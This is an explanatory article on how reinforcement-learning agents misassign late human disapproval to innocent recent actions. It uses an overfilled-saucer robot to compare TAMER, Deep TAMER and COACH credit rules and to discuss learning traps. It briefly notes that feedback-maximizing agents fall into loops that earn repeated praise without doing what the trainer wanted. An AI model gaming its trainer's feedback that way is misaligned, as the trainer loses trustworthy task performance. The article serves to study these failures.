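# Misattribution of late disapproval to recent innocent actions

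## How an agent learns from disapproval, and three ways the signal can be late

Misattribution of late disapproval is an error that can arise when a machine learns from a person's approval and disapproval. The person notices some harm and signals "bad". The learning system links that signal to whatever the machine was doing at the time, although something the machine did much earlier caused the harm. The machine then avoids a harmless activity and may repeat the harmful one. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from feedback on its own behavior. Psychologists have argued about a closely related problem in pigeons since the 1940s.

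### Learning from approval

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the basic terms of reinforcement learning. An *agent* is a program that makes decisions, called *actions*, in an *environment*. Actions change the environment's *state*, which is how things stand at a given moment. After an action, the agent may receive a *reward*, a number that serves as feedback; a negative reward is a penalty. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward it can expect. For a robot in a home, the state might include where the robot stands, what it is holding and how many towels remain in the basket, and picking up the next towel is an action.

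Whoever writes an agent's reward will leave things out. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces, kept cleaning and smeared the mess around the house. A self-driving car that minimizes travel time may drive fast through puddles and splash pedestrians. Side effects like these are unwanted changes to the environment that the agent's task objective does not mention. Better sensors alone would not solve the problem. According to the same survey, a robot may detect the scratch it has left on a wall and still have no information that scratches are undesirable. In many cases, a person has to provide that information.

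One easy way to supply it is evaluative feedback, in which a trainer watches the agent and gives positive feedback for desirable actions and negative feedback for undesirable ones (*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, 2021). People who can't demonstrate a task can usually still recognize good behavior. Designers often reduce the feedback to two values, good and bad, because a graded score requires the trainer to understand the task well and rate behavior objectively, which people find difficult (*DQN-TAMER*, 2018). Binary ratings are quick and take little effort, but each one carries little information, so the agent needs more of them (*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Pressing a "bad" button doesn't indicate what was bad, how bad it was, or when it happened.

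*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes one way an agent can change its behavior in response to disapproval. The agent picks a state and an action, such as pushing a box while on a rug, and asks a person whether that action is acceptable there. For that action in that state, it records a penalty of zero if she approves and a fixed penalty if she disapproves. A statistical model then uses her answers to predict penalties in situations she wasn't asked about. Finally, the agent makes a new plan. Its assigned task still comes first, but among the plans that do the task well enough, it chooses one with a low predicted penalty. An adjustable margin determines what counts as well enough, in this case how much longer the box may take to arrive in order to keep the rug clean.

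In that scheme the question names the action, so it is clear what the answer refers to. (The method also assumes that side effects appear immediately.) Live feedback can be ambiguous, because a person watching a robot presses the button whenever she chooses, and the learning system receives only the signal, a time stamp and whatever log of states and actions it keeps. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that designers do better to treat such feedback as a comment on behavior, roughly "that was bad", than as a reward for the agent to maximize. Agents that maximize it often fall into loops that earn repeated praise without doing what the trainer wanted. But to learn from such a comment, the system still needs a way to determine which behavior it refers to.

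### The overfilled saucer

Suppose a household robot takes one action per second. At second 0 it overfills the saucer under a plant. It moves on to other chores while the water seeps onto the floor. At second 600 the owner sees the stained floor while the robot is folding towels. At second 601 she presses "bad".

The owner is the trainer, the person whose approval and disapproval the robot learns from. The stain is the side effect, and the overfilling is its *true cause*. Folding towels is an *innocent action* because it did not contribute to the stain, although the robot was doing it when the trainer reacted. Misattribution means assigning the disapproval to the towel folding instead of the overfilling.

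The owner has made no error of judgement here. There is a stain, the robot caused it, and she is right to disapprove. She also knows perfectly well what she means, because she is looking at the floor. What goes missing between her and the robot is the reference to second 0. (She may not have that reference either. A person who finds a wet floor does not always know how it got wet.)

The robot's own task doesn't provide the missing information. The plant is watered and the towels are neatly piled, so the reward for both chores is as high as ever. The robot may also be unable to perceive the stain. In their 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues allow for an agent that can observe a side effect only through the penalty. So the robot has one button press to learn from, and it comes about 600 actions after its cause.

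### Onset, noticing and reaction

The 601 seconds have three parts. The *onset delay* runs from the true cause until the side effect becomes visible, the *noticing delay* from then until the trainer sees it, and the *reaction delay* from then until she gives the signal. If the stain first shows at second 400, the onset delay is 400 seconds, the noticing delay 200 and the reaction delay 1. If it first shows at second 60 instead, the onset delay is 60 seconds and the noticing delay 540, but the robot still receives the same signal at second 601.

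*Credit Assignment* (2023) explains that research on dynamic decision making uses the term "feedback delay" for the whole gap between a decision and the observation of its outcome. For the saucer, that gap is 600 seconds. It includes the time the stain takes to form and the time the owner takes to notice it, and shortening one can leave the other unchanged. An owner who never left the room would notice the stain almost as soon as it formed, but she would still have to wait for it to form. If the house is empty, even a stain that forms within seconds goes unseen until someone returns.

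Onset delay depends on how the harm develops, and it has no general limit. Some harms also have no single moment of origin. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, study people who supervise an autonomous agent and take over the controls when it errs. A takeover is a different kind of signal from a button press, but it is late for similar reasons. One reason they give is that small errors may become apparent only after they accumulate. For example, a vehicle may drift gradually until someone notices that it is well off its path. The cause is then a series of actions, and the point where the onset delay begins is somewhat arbitrary. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) likewise suggests that feedback on errors that build up over time may be harder to assign to particular events. For systems that recommend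 or advise, Saisubramanian and colleagues mention in their survey effects on human health and the climate, where the harm may not be immediate.

Noticing delay depends on the supervisor's attention, and it too has no upper limit. Zhu and colleagues mention that supervisors can be distracted, and that they watch less closely as the agent improves and they come to trust it. If that is right, noticing delays should tend to grow as a robot gets better at its chores, and people would discover its rare remaining mistakes the latest. Constant supervision would prevent this, but a robot that needs watching all day would save its owner very little work. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022), who consider a form of feedback that needs constant human oversight, also concede that such oversight may be infeasible in many settings.

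Reaction delay is different in kind because it is only the time the trainer takes to respond after seeing the stain. MacGlashan and colleagues put this at typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The owner's one second is a little slower, and she would take about as long to react if the plant had stood in water for ten days.

The delay in responding is reliably short only if the trainer acts as soon as she sees the harm, and she might finish a phone call first. When Zhu and colleagues collected their data, the human expert could sometimes see the agent slowly making a mistake and may have waited to find out whether it would recover. *DQN-TAMER* adds that the delay varies with people's concentration and the complexity of the situation. The delays in onset and noticing are not reliably short even for a trainer who always responds at once, because she cannot guarantee that a side effect will show itself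 quickly or that she will be in the room when it does.

Because reaction delay is short, designers can correct for it. The method of MacGlashan and colleagues, for instance, ties each signal to what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps earlier. In the saucer example, moving the penalty back by one second doesn't help, because the robot was folding towels at second 600 as well as at second 601. It would need a correction of 601 seconds, and it can't get that number from the signal. Whether any of the penalty reaches second 0 then depends on the rule's credit window, the stretch of past time over which the rule spreads a signal.

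### One signal, two errors

*Credit assignment* means deciding how much of a reward or penalty each past action receives, so "credit" includes blame. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues consider it pressing because most decision problems give feedback late and with little indication of which actions caused it. According to *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022), crediting the wrong actions misleads an agent and can slow its learning.

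The robotics company Physical Intelligence has trained a robot to fold laundry and make espresso (*π*0.6*, 2025). If the robot picks up the portafilter, the handled holder for the ground coffee, in the wrong way, it may struggle to insert it into the machine. The trouble appears only at the insertion, but correct credit assignment would mark the grasp as the bad action.

The saucer is a harder case. A badly held portafilter stays in the robot's hand until the insertion fails, so the evidence of the early mistake is still there. Nothing similar links an overfilled saucer to a towel, because the robot has since put down the watering can and done several unrelated things, and it may have no camera pointed at the floor.

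When the press arrives at second 601, the towel folding can receive an undeserved penalty, and the overfilling can receive none. The first mistake leaves the owner with unfolded laundry, and the second leads to more stains.

Penalizing an innocent action and failing to penalize the true cause are separate mistakes, because a learning system can divide a penalty among many actions, and more than one signal can bear on the same action. Suppose the system spreads each disapproval over the preceding fifteen minutes. The overfilling and the towel folding then each get a share, so the towel folding is penalized undeservedly even though the system hasn't missed the true cause. Or suppose the owner catches the robot at the plant the next morning and presses "bad" while the saucer is brimming over. The overfilling now has its penalty, but the towel folding keeps the one it already had.

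The opposite combination is just as easy to produce. If the owner never notices the stain, she never presses the button, so the robot isn't discouraged from any innocent action but keeps overfilling saucers. The same happens if a cautious designer has the system discard every disapproval whose target it cannot establish, so the robot keeps folding towels but also keeps spilling water on the floor. Anyone checking such a robot therefore has to look for both errors, because a robot that folds towels without hesitation may have learned nothing about watering plants.

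If the robot goes on avoiding the towels, the result is *superstitious avoidance*, which means lasting avoidance of an action because a penalty once coincided with it, without a causal link. The vocabulary goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, he fed hungry pigeons at fixed intervals, regardless of what they were doing, and described birds that behaved as if their movements brought the food. Skinner's case concerned food rather than punishment, and *Predictable Peckers*, a letter to the psychology magazine *Observer*, rejects his explanation by accidental pairing. The term is still useful, and it does not require a robot to have beliefs about luck. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, treats superstition as a question of how well animals and people recognize a causal relation between an action and its consequence,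 and that question applies equally well to a machine.

Skinner also noted that a species able to learn from one experience "is vulnerable to adventitious reinforcement", that is, to accidental pairings (*Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Chapter 6, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). Designers of robots that learn from people want something close to that ability. Feedback takes human effort, so they aim for robots that learn as fast as possible from as little of it as possible, according to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A robot that changes its behavior after a single press of a disapproval button would save its owner effort, but if she presses the button because of a stain it left earlier while it is folding her towels, it could learn to stop folding towels.

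## Theory: which action a late penalty falls on

When the owner presses "bad" at second 601, the robot has a log of 601 one-second actions and a single feedback value of −1. A learning rule has to link that value to one or more of those actions. Most rules for live human feedback rely on an assumption about how quickly people respond, and that assumption largely determines which action is penalized.

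### The trainer as forecaster

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns to predict the feedback its trainer would give for each action in each state, and it takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a label for its recent behavior and learns by fitting its predictions to these labels.

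The remaining problem is credit assignment, since a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning can concern anything in the agent's past. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes this difficulty because she can think through an action's long-term effects and judge it moments after it happens. Knox, Stone and Breazeal therefore treat a press as a "trivially delayed, full judgment" of what the robot has just done in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. Their *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* says that human instruction can speed up learning partly because people can model a behavior's delayed outcome and respond immediately.

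The premise is reasonable for harm that a person can foresee. If the owner is standing beside the plant at second 0 and sees the water reach the brim, she knows what will happen to the floor. She presses "bad" a second later, before there is any stain. The premise fails if she is in another room, or if she is watching but doesn't realize that the saucer will overflow. Knox and Stone leave such cases to future work on how TAMER might need to change when a trainer can't judge behavior promptly because the behavior is sometimes hidden or its results are delayed.

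TAMER also relies on the "full judgment" part of the premise. The agent considers only the feedback it predicts for its next action. Learning that people disapprove of stained floors would not stop the robot from overfilling a saucer, because the stain comes later. To learn not to overfill, the robot has to attach the disapproval to the pouring.

Other agents look ahead and multiply future rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone found that earlier systems trained by people used factors between 0.7 and 0.99, whereas programmers who write a reward function rarely go below 0.9. The system with the factor of 0.99 took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead shrank to about 13% of its value. For a robot that acts once per second, the same factor would shrink a penalty 600 steps ahead to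 about 0.24%. Farsighted agents have an advantage here because a stain is an outcome, and Knox and colleagues point out in their robot study that trainers could teach such agents which outcomes are right or wrong. But in the 2014 experiments, farsighted agents tended to fall into loops that earned repeated praise when a task ended at a goal.

### Blame within four seconds

Even a prompt trainer can't label individual actions if they come too fast. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris and Mountain Car. The Tetris agent made less than one move per second, and trainers could easily judge each one. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so several actions went by before anyone could respond.

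Knox and Stone added a credit assigner for such cases. They assume that each signal is about a single action, and that the designer can supply a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. An action's credit is the probability that the trainer meant that action. The credits for one signal add to 1, and the algorithm drops actions whose credit has fallen close to zero. Knox and Stone concede that people will sometimes have more than one action in mind, but expect little harm because neighboring actions share the credit.

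Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to a neural network that learned to play an Atari bowling game from screen images with 15 minutes of human feedback. They weight each pairing of an action with a signal as follows:

weight = ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*, from (feedback time − action end) to (feedback time − action start)

Here *f* is the assumed distribution of delays. The two limits are the shortest and longest delays possible if the trainer meant that action, and the integral is the probability that her delay lies between them. Warnell and colleagues assume that every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds is equally likely, so *f* is 1/3.8 inside that range and zero outside it.

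The running example does not come from these papers. The calculations here and in the rest of the section apply the published rules to it. The robot's last second of towel folding runs from second 600 to second 601, so its possible delays run from 0 to 1 second. Only delays above 0.2 seconds count, so its weight is 0.8/3.8, or about 0.21. Each of the three seconds before that lies entirely within the range that counts and gets 1/3.8, or about 0.26. These four weights add up to 1. The overfilling ended 600 seconds before the press, so its weight is exactly 0.

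Warnell and colleagues never train on pairs with zero weight, so this press adds nothing about the overfilling to the stored examples, and further training on those examples can't recover it. The rule also can't represent the possibility that the owner meant something older, because it divides all of its probability among the last four seconds. For most presses, the target probably does fall within that window.

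A distribution with a long tail would not change much. Knox and Stone illustrate their method with a gamma distribution, which never quite reaches zero. For the overfilling it gives a probability with more than 900 zeros after the decimal point, and their algorithm would have dropped the action long before. (The choice of distribution does matter for prompt feedback: *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* reports that Deep TAMER did far better with a uniform distribution than with a gamma distribution.)

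Errors can occur even inside the window. Knox and colleagues trained a wheeled robot called Nexi to move in relation to an object that the trainer carried around. Nexi's movement took a moment to change visibly after it chose a new action, so a trainer who reacted to what she saw could have her feedback credited to the wrong action. The researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, which gave the trainer enough time to see what she was judging. This remedy would be impractical for the saucer, because every action would have to last ten minutes.

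### Looking further back

The weighting formula does not require short delays. A designer who knew that owners notice stains after about ten minutes could assume a delay of between 590 and 610 seconds. The overfilling would then get a weight of 0.05, the towel folding would get none, and the remaining 0.95 would fall on whatever the robot did just before and after it filled the saucer. That is a much better guess for stains, but when the robot drops a cup and the owner presses "bad" a second later, the same rule penalizes whatever the robot was doing ten minutes earlier.

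The designer could allow for both possibilities by putting half the probability on delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds and spreading the other half evenly over the past hour. The last four seconds of towel folding would still get about half the blame, and the overfilling would get about 0.014%.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method of MacGlashan and colleagues, changes the policy directly instead of predicting feedback. Approval makes recent actions more likely, and disapproval makes them less likely. The agent spreads each signal over recent actions using an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of past actions. At every step, it multiplies the whole record by a decay factor λ, slightly below 1, and adds the newest action, so an action *k* steps back has a strength of λᵏ. When a signal arrives, the agent adjusts the policy in proportion to these strengths. A fixed shift of a few steps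 allows for the trainer's reaction delay.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a small mobile robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer had buttons for ordinary approval (+1), disapproval (−1) and strong approval (+4). Approval and disapproval used a decay factor of 0.95, which halves the record of an action in about half a second and leaves only 1% of it after three seconds. Strong approval used 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to halve the record. The trainer needed this slower decay for a technique borrowed from animal training, which was to teach the robot to follow a pink ball, use the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then reward the entire approach with one press. There was no button for strong disapproval, so disapproval always applied to the last few seconds of behavior.

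Suppose a household robot had such a button, with a decay factor of 0.999 per one-second step. The table gives the share of one press that each rule assigns to different parts of the log. For simplicity, it leaves out COACH's fixed shift.

| Rule | Last second of folding | Overfilling | Other 599 actions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER, delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds | 21% | 0 | 79% |
| Trace, decay 0.95 per step | 5% | practically 0 | 95% |
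| Trace, decay 0.999 per step | 0.22% | 0.12% | 99.66% |
| Even spread over the log | 0.17% | 0.17% | 99.67% |

With the slow decay, the overfilling gets some of the blame, but only about 0.12%. No fading trace can give it more than an even spread would, because it is the oldest action in the log and so always gets the smallest share. An even spread gives every action 1/601 of the blame, which in effect turns the press into a trajectory label, a single judgement on the whole sequence.

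Long activities receive even more of the blame because they take up more of the log. If the robot had been folding towels for a minute, about 13% of the blame under the slow trace would fall on the folding, over a hundred times as much as on the overfilling.

COACH applies the signal to the newest action at full strength, whatever the decay factor. A slower decay increases the blame on older actions without reducing the blame on recent ones, so the total isn't fixed. At a decay factor of 0.999, the press that caused the overfilling receives about 55% of the full signal, and each of the 600 innocent actions receives between 55% and 100%.

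### From labels to an estimate

How much a stray penalty matters depends on what else the robot has learned about the same action. Deep TAMER's training objective makes this easy to work out. For each pairing of an action with a signal, Warnell and colleagues define a loss, a measure of error that training tries to make small:

loss = weight × (estimate − label)²

If labels for other actions don't affect an action's estimate, and all its own labels have the same weight, the estimate that minimizes the total loss is the average of those labels. The loss is the weight times the sum of the squared gaps between the estimate and each label. Its slope is twice the weight times the sum of the signed gaps, which is zero when the gaps above and below the estimate cancel out, as they do at the average.

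If towel folding has received eight approvals and two stray disapprovals, its estimate is (8 − 2)/10, or +0.6. The robot still predicts approval for folding, although less than it should. If folding has received one stray disapproval and nothing else, its estimate is −1, the lowest possible value. The estimate would be the same if the owner had objected to every towel the robot folded.

The weight has dropped out of the answer. A single label with a weight of 1/601 leads to an estimate of −1 just as surely as a label with a weight of 0.26, because nothing pulls in the other direction. A small weight only makes each training step smaller, and Deep TAMER takes many steps, since it stores labeled examples and keeps retraining on them between signals. Widening the window in this method therefore doesn't make a stray penalty milder in the long run. It gives the same penalty to more actions. (In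 practice a neural network doesn't treat actions in isolation, so a label for folding towels may also affect the estimate for folding sheets.)

Silence does not correct the estimate. If the owner watches contentedly while the robot folds, TAMER makes no update, because, as Knox and Stone explain, she may not be paying attention or may have stopped training. Deep TAMER creates examples only when feedback arrives, and COACH leaves the policy unchanged without it. If silence counted as mild approval, overfilling the saucer would earn approval too, because the owner stayed silent for ten minutes afterward.

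Knox and colleagues took precautions to keep a few early penalties from making the robot Nexi avoid an action completely. Nexi estimated the feedback for an action from the most similar situations in which it had taken that action before, and it shrank each past label toward zero more when the situation was more different. This removed at most about 70% of a label, and nothing if the situation was identical. Nexi also averaged over only a few past situations, three if it had ten examples. With eight approvals and two stray disapprovals, the estimate in a familiar situation could be about −0.33 if both disapprovals were among the three most similar examples.

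Other versions of TAMER handle a shared signal differently, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* sets out their formulas side by side. The version on Nexi splits the signal by multiplying the feedback by each action's credit to get that action's label. If the credit is spread evenly over 601 actions, one press gives each action a label of about −0.0017, whereas Deep TAMER would give each a full −1 with a small weight. Splitting protects the towel folding, because such a small label gives the agent little reason to avoid an action, but it protects the overfilling equally.

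The 2009 version compares the whole feedback signal with a sum of its predictions for recent actions, each weighted by that action's credit, and corrects the predictions if the two differ. This lets knowledge about one action affect the blame for another. Suppose that towel folding and overfilling share the credit equally, and that frequent approvals keep the prediction for folding at +1. A press of −1 then matches the sum only if the prediction for overfilling is −3, because half of +1 and half of −3 add up to −1. If the pattern recurs, the blame gradually shifts to overfilling. Deep TAMER compares the prediction for each action with the press separately, so it can't make this inference. Neither method can blame an action outside its window, and Knox and Stone set theirs for Mountain Car at 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

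### When repetition helps

With a narrow window, the estimates for the innocent actions recover over time. The robot will overfill many saucers, and the owner will catch it during many different chores, so the stray disapprovals fall on towels one week and on dusting the next, and ordinary approvals for both chores outnumber them. But none of these disapprovals labels the overfilling, however often it happens.

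A wide window can do better if the innocent actions vary independently of the cause, because averaging over many sessions can then identify the cause even when no single press does. Suppose the robot works for fifteen minutes a day and the window covers the whole session. On 10 days out of 20 it overfills the saucer. It also folds towels on 10 days, chosen by coin toss, and in a typical run 5 of them are overfilling days. At the end of each session the owner presses "bad" if she finds a stain and "good" if she doesn't. Overfilling gets 10 disapprovals, so its estimate is −1. Folding gets 5 approvals and 5 disapprovals, which average to 0, and watering the plant without spilling averages +1.

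The averages can still be wrong early on. After four days of folding, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four were overfilling days, in which case the estimate for folding would be −1. More days correct this, as long as the robot keeps folding.

If the robot always folds towels on the same days that it waters the plant, more days of data can't show which action the owner disapproved of. Suppose that it folds towels on the 10 days when it overfills the saucer and never on the others. Both actions then have identical labels, which average −1. The owner would have to break the routine, for example by having the robot fold towels on a day when it doesn't water the plant. Household robots seem likely to run into this problem, because chores tend to follow a schedule.

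Independence is also not enough if the owner only complains. If she stays silent on clean days in the coin-toss example, the folding has 5 disapprovals, no approvals, and an estimate of −1, the same as the overfilling. Everything else the robot did on a day with a stain also has an estimate of −1. In Deep TAMER, good days count only if someone presses a button on them, and a person who has found nothing wrong has little reason to do so.

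Too much praise during the session causes the opposite error, because a wide window spreads approvals as well. If the owner praises the robot for three other chores in the ten minutes after it overfills the saucer, the overfilling gets a share of each approval. With equal weights, the three approvals and one disapproval average +0.5, so the robot learns that she approves of overfilling the saucer.

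### What the convergence analysis assumes about delay

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analyze mathematically what policy COACH reaches after long training. They consider three things a trainer's feedback could mean: the immediate reward for the agent's latest action (reward feedback), whether that action was the one the trainer wanted (policy feedback), or how much better it was than the agent's usual behavior (advantage feedback). They find that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two because it leaves out the discount factor. They prove that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three, at least to a policy that small changes can't readily improve.

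E-COACH keeps a trace that doesn't decay within an episode, which is one run of the task, so every press affects every earlier action in the episode. The rule still converges because the effects of misplaced disapproval can cancel out, which they don't in Deep TAMER's averages. When COACH makes one action less likely, it makes the alternatives more likely. Suppose that in a given situation a robot folds towels half the time and dusts half the time, and that a stain will bring disapproval either way. In the standard form of the rule, a press after folding lowers the robot's preference for folding by 0.5 units, and a press after dusting raises it by 0.5. Over many presses these changes average out to zero, even if the owner never gives any approval.

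The cancellation takes longer when the robot has settled habits. If it folds 99 times out of 100, each press after folding lowers its preference for folding by only 0.01, and the rare press after dusting raises it by 0.99. The average change is still zero, but the changes all go in one direction for weeks. MacGlashan and colleagues also used a faster variant on their robot. This variant changes the preference for the chosen action directly and makes no matching adjustment to the other actions, so the errors need not cancel.

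The proofs by Shah and colleagues do not model delay. They treat feedback as a function of the current state and the action just taken, and omit the fixed shift that MacGlashan and colleagues used for reaction time. Under policy feedback, feedback must be 1 whenever the robot does what the owner wants. The owner wants her towels folded, so disapproval that arrives during the folding violates this assumption. It also violates the assumption of advantage feedback, because folding towels was no worse than what the robot usually does.

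Reward feedback can accommodate the saucer if the definition of the state is stretched to include the stain and the fact that the owner has just seen it. Her press is then a penalty for being in that state, and an undecayed trace connects it to the overfilling and all the other earlier actions. Over many episodes, the effects on the innocent actions cancel and the effect on the overfilling remains. The discount factor has to be very close to 1 for this to matter. Over 600 one-second steps, the penalty keeps about 55% of its value at a discount factor of 0.999 per second, but only about 0.24% at 0.99. Shah and colleagues cite behavioral evidence that human trainers don't typically give this kind of feedback.

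The paper offers no comparable proof for TAMER. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, with feedback computed by a program and no delay, TAMER did well under policy feedback, had difficulty with advantage feedback and did badly under reward feedback. The paper attributes the last result to TAMER's assumption that the trainer has already taken the future into account. An owner who reacts to a stain when she finds it hasn't done that, so her press resembles reward feedback, the kind TAMER handled worst.

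Even for E-COACH, the theorem concerns averages over many episodes and does not specify how many presses the robot needs to learn. One press at second 601 is a single sample, and the owner would have to tolerate many more stains before the average of such samples came close to the one in the proof.

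## Theory: why the harmless action stays avoided while the cause is repeated

In the coin-toss example, the estimate for towel folding recovered because the robot kept folding towels. But a robot may stop folding them after a stray disapproval. A TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, so if folding has a predicted feedback of −1 and every other chore has 0, the robot does something else. It then collects no new labels for folding, and the estimate stays at −1.

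### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*. They argue that learning alone can lead people and organizations to avoid risky or novel options, a tendency researchers usually attribute to traits such as risk aversion. A learner that repeats what has worked gathers little evidence about options that began badly, even though some of them are better than they first appeared.

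*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives the example of someone who tries a good weekly lecture series and happens to hear a boring talk. If she stays away afterward, she will go on thinking the series is boring. Someone who hears the one good talk in a dull series keeps attending and soon finds out that the other talks are dull.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) uses a small model to show that a learner can form a biased belief about an option without avoiding it completely. The option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. It then averages all its samples.

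Suppose the first two samples average +1. They sum to 2, the next ten add nothing on average, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further sample leaves the expected final average at −2/3. The good start washes out and the bad start mostly remains. Over all learners the final average comes to −0.141, and 58.7% of them end below zero, although all they did was take an average. The general formula for this kind of policy is:

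bias = −σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / [√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)]

Here *k* is the number of first samples, *h* the number of further samples after a good start, *l* the number after a bad start, and σ the standard deviation. If a robot never goes back to the towels, *l* = 0 and the bias is −0.235 instead of −0.141.

Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any distribution of payoffs, provided that a better first impression always leads to more samples. Giving recent payoffs more weight doesn't remove the bias. It also partly affects Bayesian learners, which follow probability theory and allow for sample size. Their beliefs are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, more than half of these learners end up with a lower estimate of the average payoff than they started with.

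In Denrell's model the option really did give poor results at first, through bad luck, whereas the disapproval during towel folding was about something else. This makes little difference to whether the error persists. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, cite earlier work showing that such traps can occur whatever mechanism produced the initial bias, as long as exploring has some downside. The difference becomes important when the robot tries folding towels again.

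### Beekeepers who stay away

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term *learning trap* for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In their 2015 experiment, 101 people played beekeepers who encountered 16 varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. A combination of two features, such as six legs and stripes, marked a quarter of the varieties as dangerous. At each hive, the player either harvested or stayed away. Harvesting earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and cost 10 cents if they were dangerous.

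One group found out what was in every hive, and the other didn't find out about the hives they avoided. After 64 hives, everyone took a test without feedback. The fully informed group chose correctly 81.5% of the time and the other group 71.5%. The fully informed group guessed that 28.2% of hives were dangerous and the other group guessed 35.8%, though this difference was only marginally significant. The true figure was 25%.

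The typical mistake was to follow one feature and ignore the other. After a few stings from striped bees with six legs, a player might decide that six legs mean danger. She then also avoids spotted bees with six legs, which are harmless, and misses a third of the friendly hives. She never gets stung, so she has no reason to reconsider.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated a learner that shifts its attention toward whichever features seem to predict outcomes. It fell into the trap when it received feedback only on bees it approached. When it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials, whether or not it had approached the bee, no bias developed. The learner in the trap therefore had enough feedback overall, but too little about the bees it avoided.

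Later versions of the game mostly used payoffs of +1 and −3 points. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that in the 2018 version, fewer than 25% of people learned the full rule if avoiding a bee gave no feedback. In the paper's own replication, 39.1% of players without that feedback were using a one-feature rule at the final test. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) found 21.3% of players in the trap without feedback on avoided bees and 5.3% with it. The share in the trap rose to 42.7% when the researchers arranged the early trials so that a single feature seemed to explain the first large losses.

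Of the claims in the saucer story, these experiments support only the one about persistence. The players were people, and every sting came immediately and from the right hive. Their mistake was to group the bees wrongly. Rich and Gureckis wrote in 2015 that the simpler effect, in which someone gives up on a single option after bad luck, has proved "surprisingly difficult to produce in laboratory settings". In their simulation, the persistent bias disappeared when they switched off shifts in attention. Grouping could also matter for a robot. If its neural network represents towels, sheets and shirts similarly, one press during the towels might make it avoid all laundry, even though nobody ever disapproved of the sheets.

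### The true cause

According to the hot stove theory, a learner that overrates an action keeps choosing it, and the disappointing outcomes lower its estimate. Our robot also keeps overfilling the saucer, but with a narrow credit window it attributes the disappointing outcome to another chore, so its estimate of overfilling doesn't fall.

The owner may even praise the overfilling without knowing it. She likes to see her plant watered, so she presses "good" as the robot tips the can, then leaves the room before the water reaches the brim. If the robot's log has a single entry for pouring until the can is empty, her approval applies to the whole action, including the spill. The task reward for a watered plant also reinforces that action.

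### Six chores, six leaks

Suppose the robot has six interchangeable chores, none of which has ever received a label. Every estimate starts at 0. After each label, the robot moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that label:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × label

This is gentler than averaging the labels, which gives −1 to a chore whose only label is a disapproval. Each morning the robot waters the plant, overfills the saucer and gets a "good" for the pouring. It then picks at random among the chores with the highest estimate, or returns to its dock if every estimate is negative. Later the owner finds a new leak and presses "bad", which counts against whatever chore the robot is doing at the time.

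| Day | Chore under way at the press | Chores still at 0 | Estimate for watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folding towels | 5 | +0.10 |
| 2 | Dusting | 4 | +0.19 |
| 3 | Sweeping | 3 | +0.27 |
| 4 | Making the bed | 2 | +0.34 |
| 5 | Loading the dishwasher | 1 | +0.41 |
| 6 | Emptying the bins | 0 | +0.47 |

By the end of day 6 each chore stands at −0.1. On day 7 the robot waters the plant, which is the only job it still does. It floods the floor and goes back to its dock.

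The penalties are tiny, but the robot compares each chore only with the dock and the chores still at 0. A learning rate of 0.01 would leave the chores at −0.01, and the robot would still end up idle.

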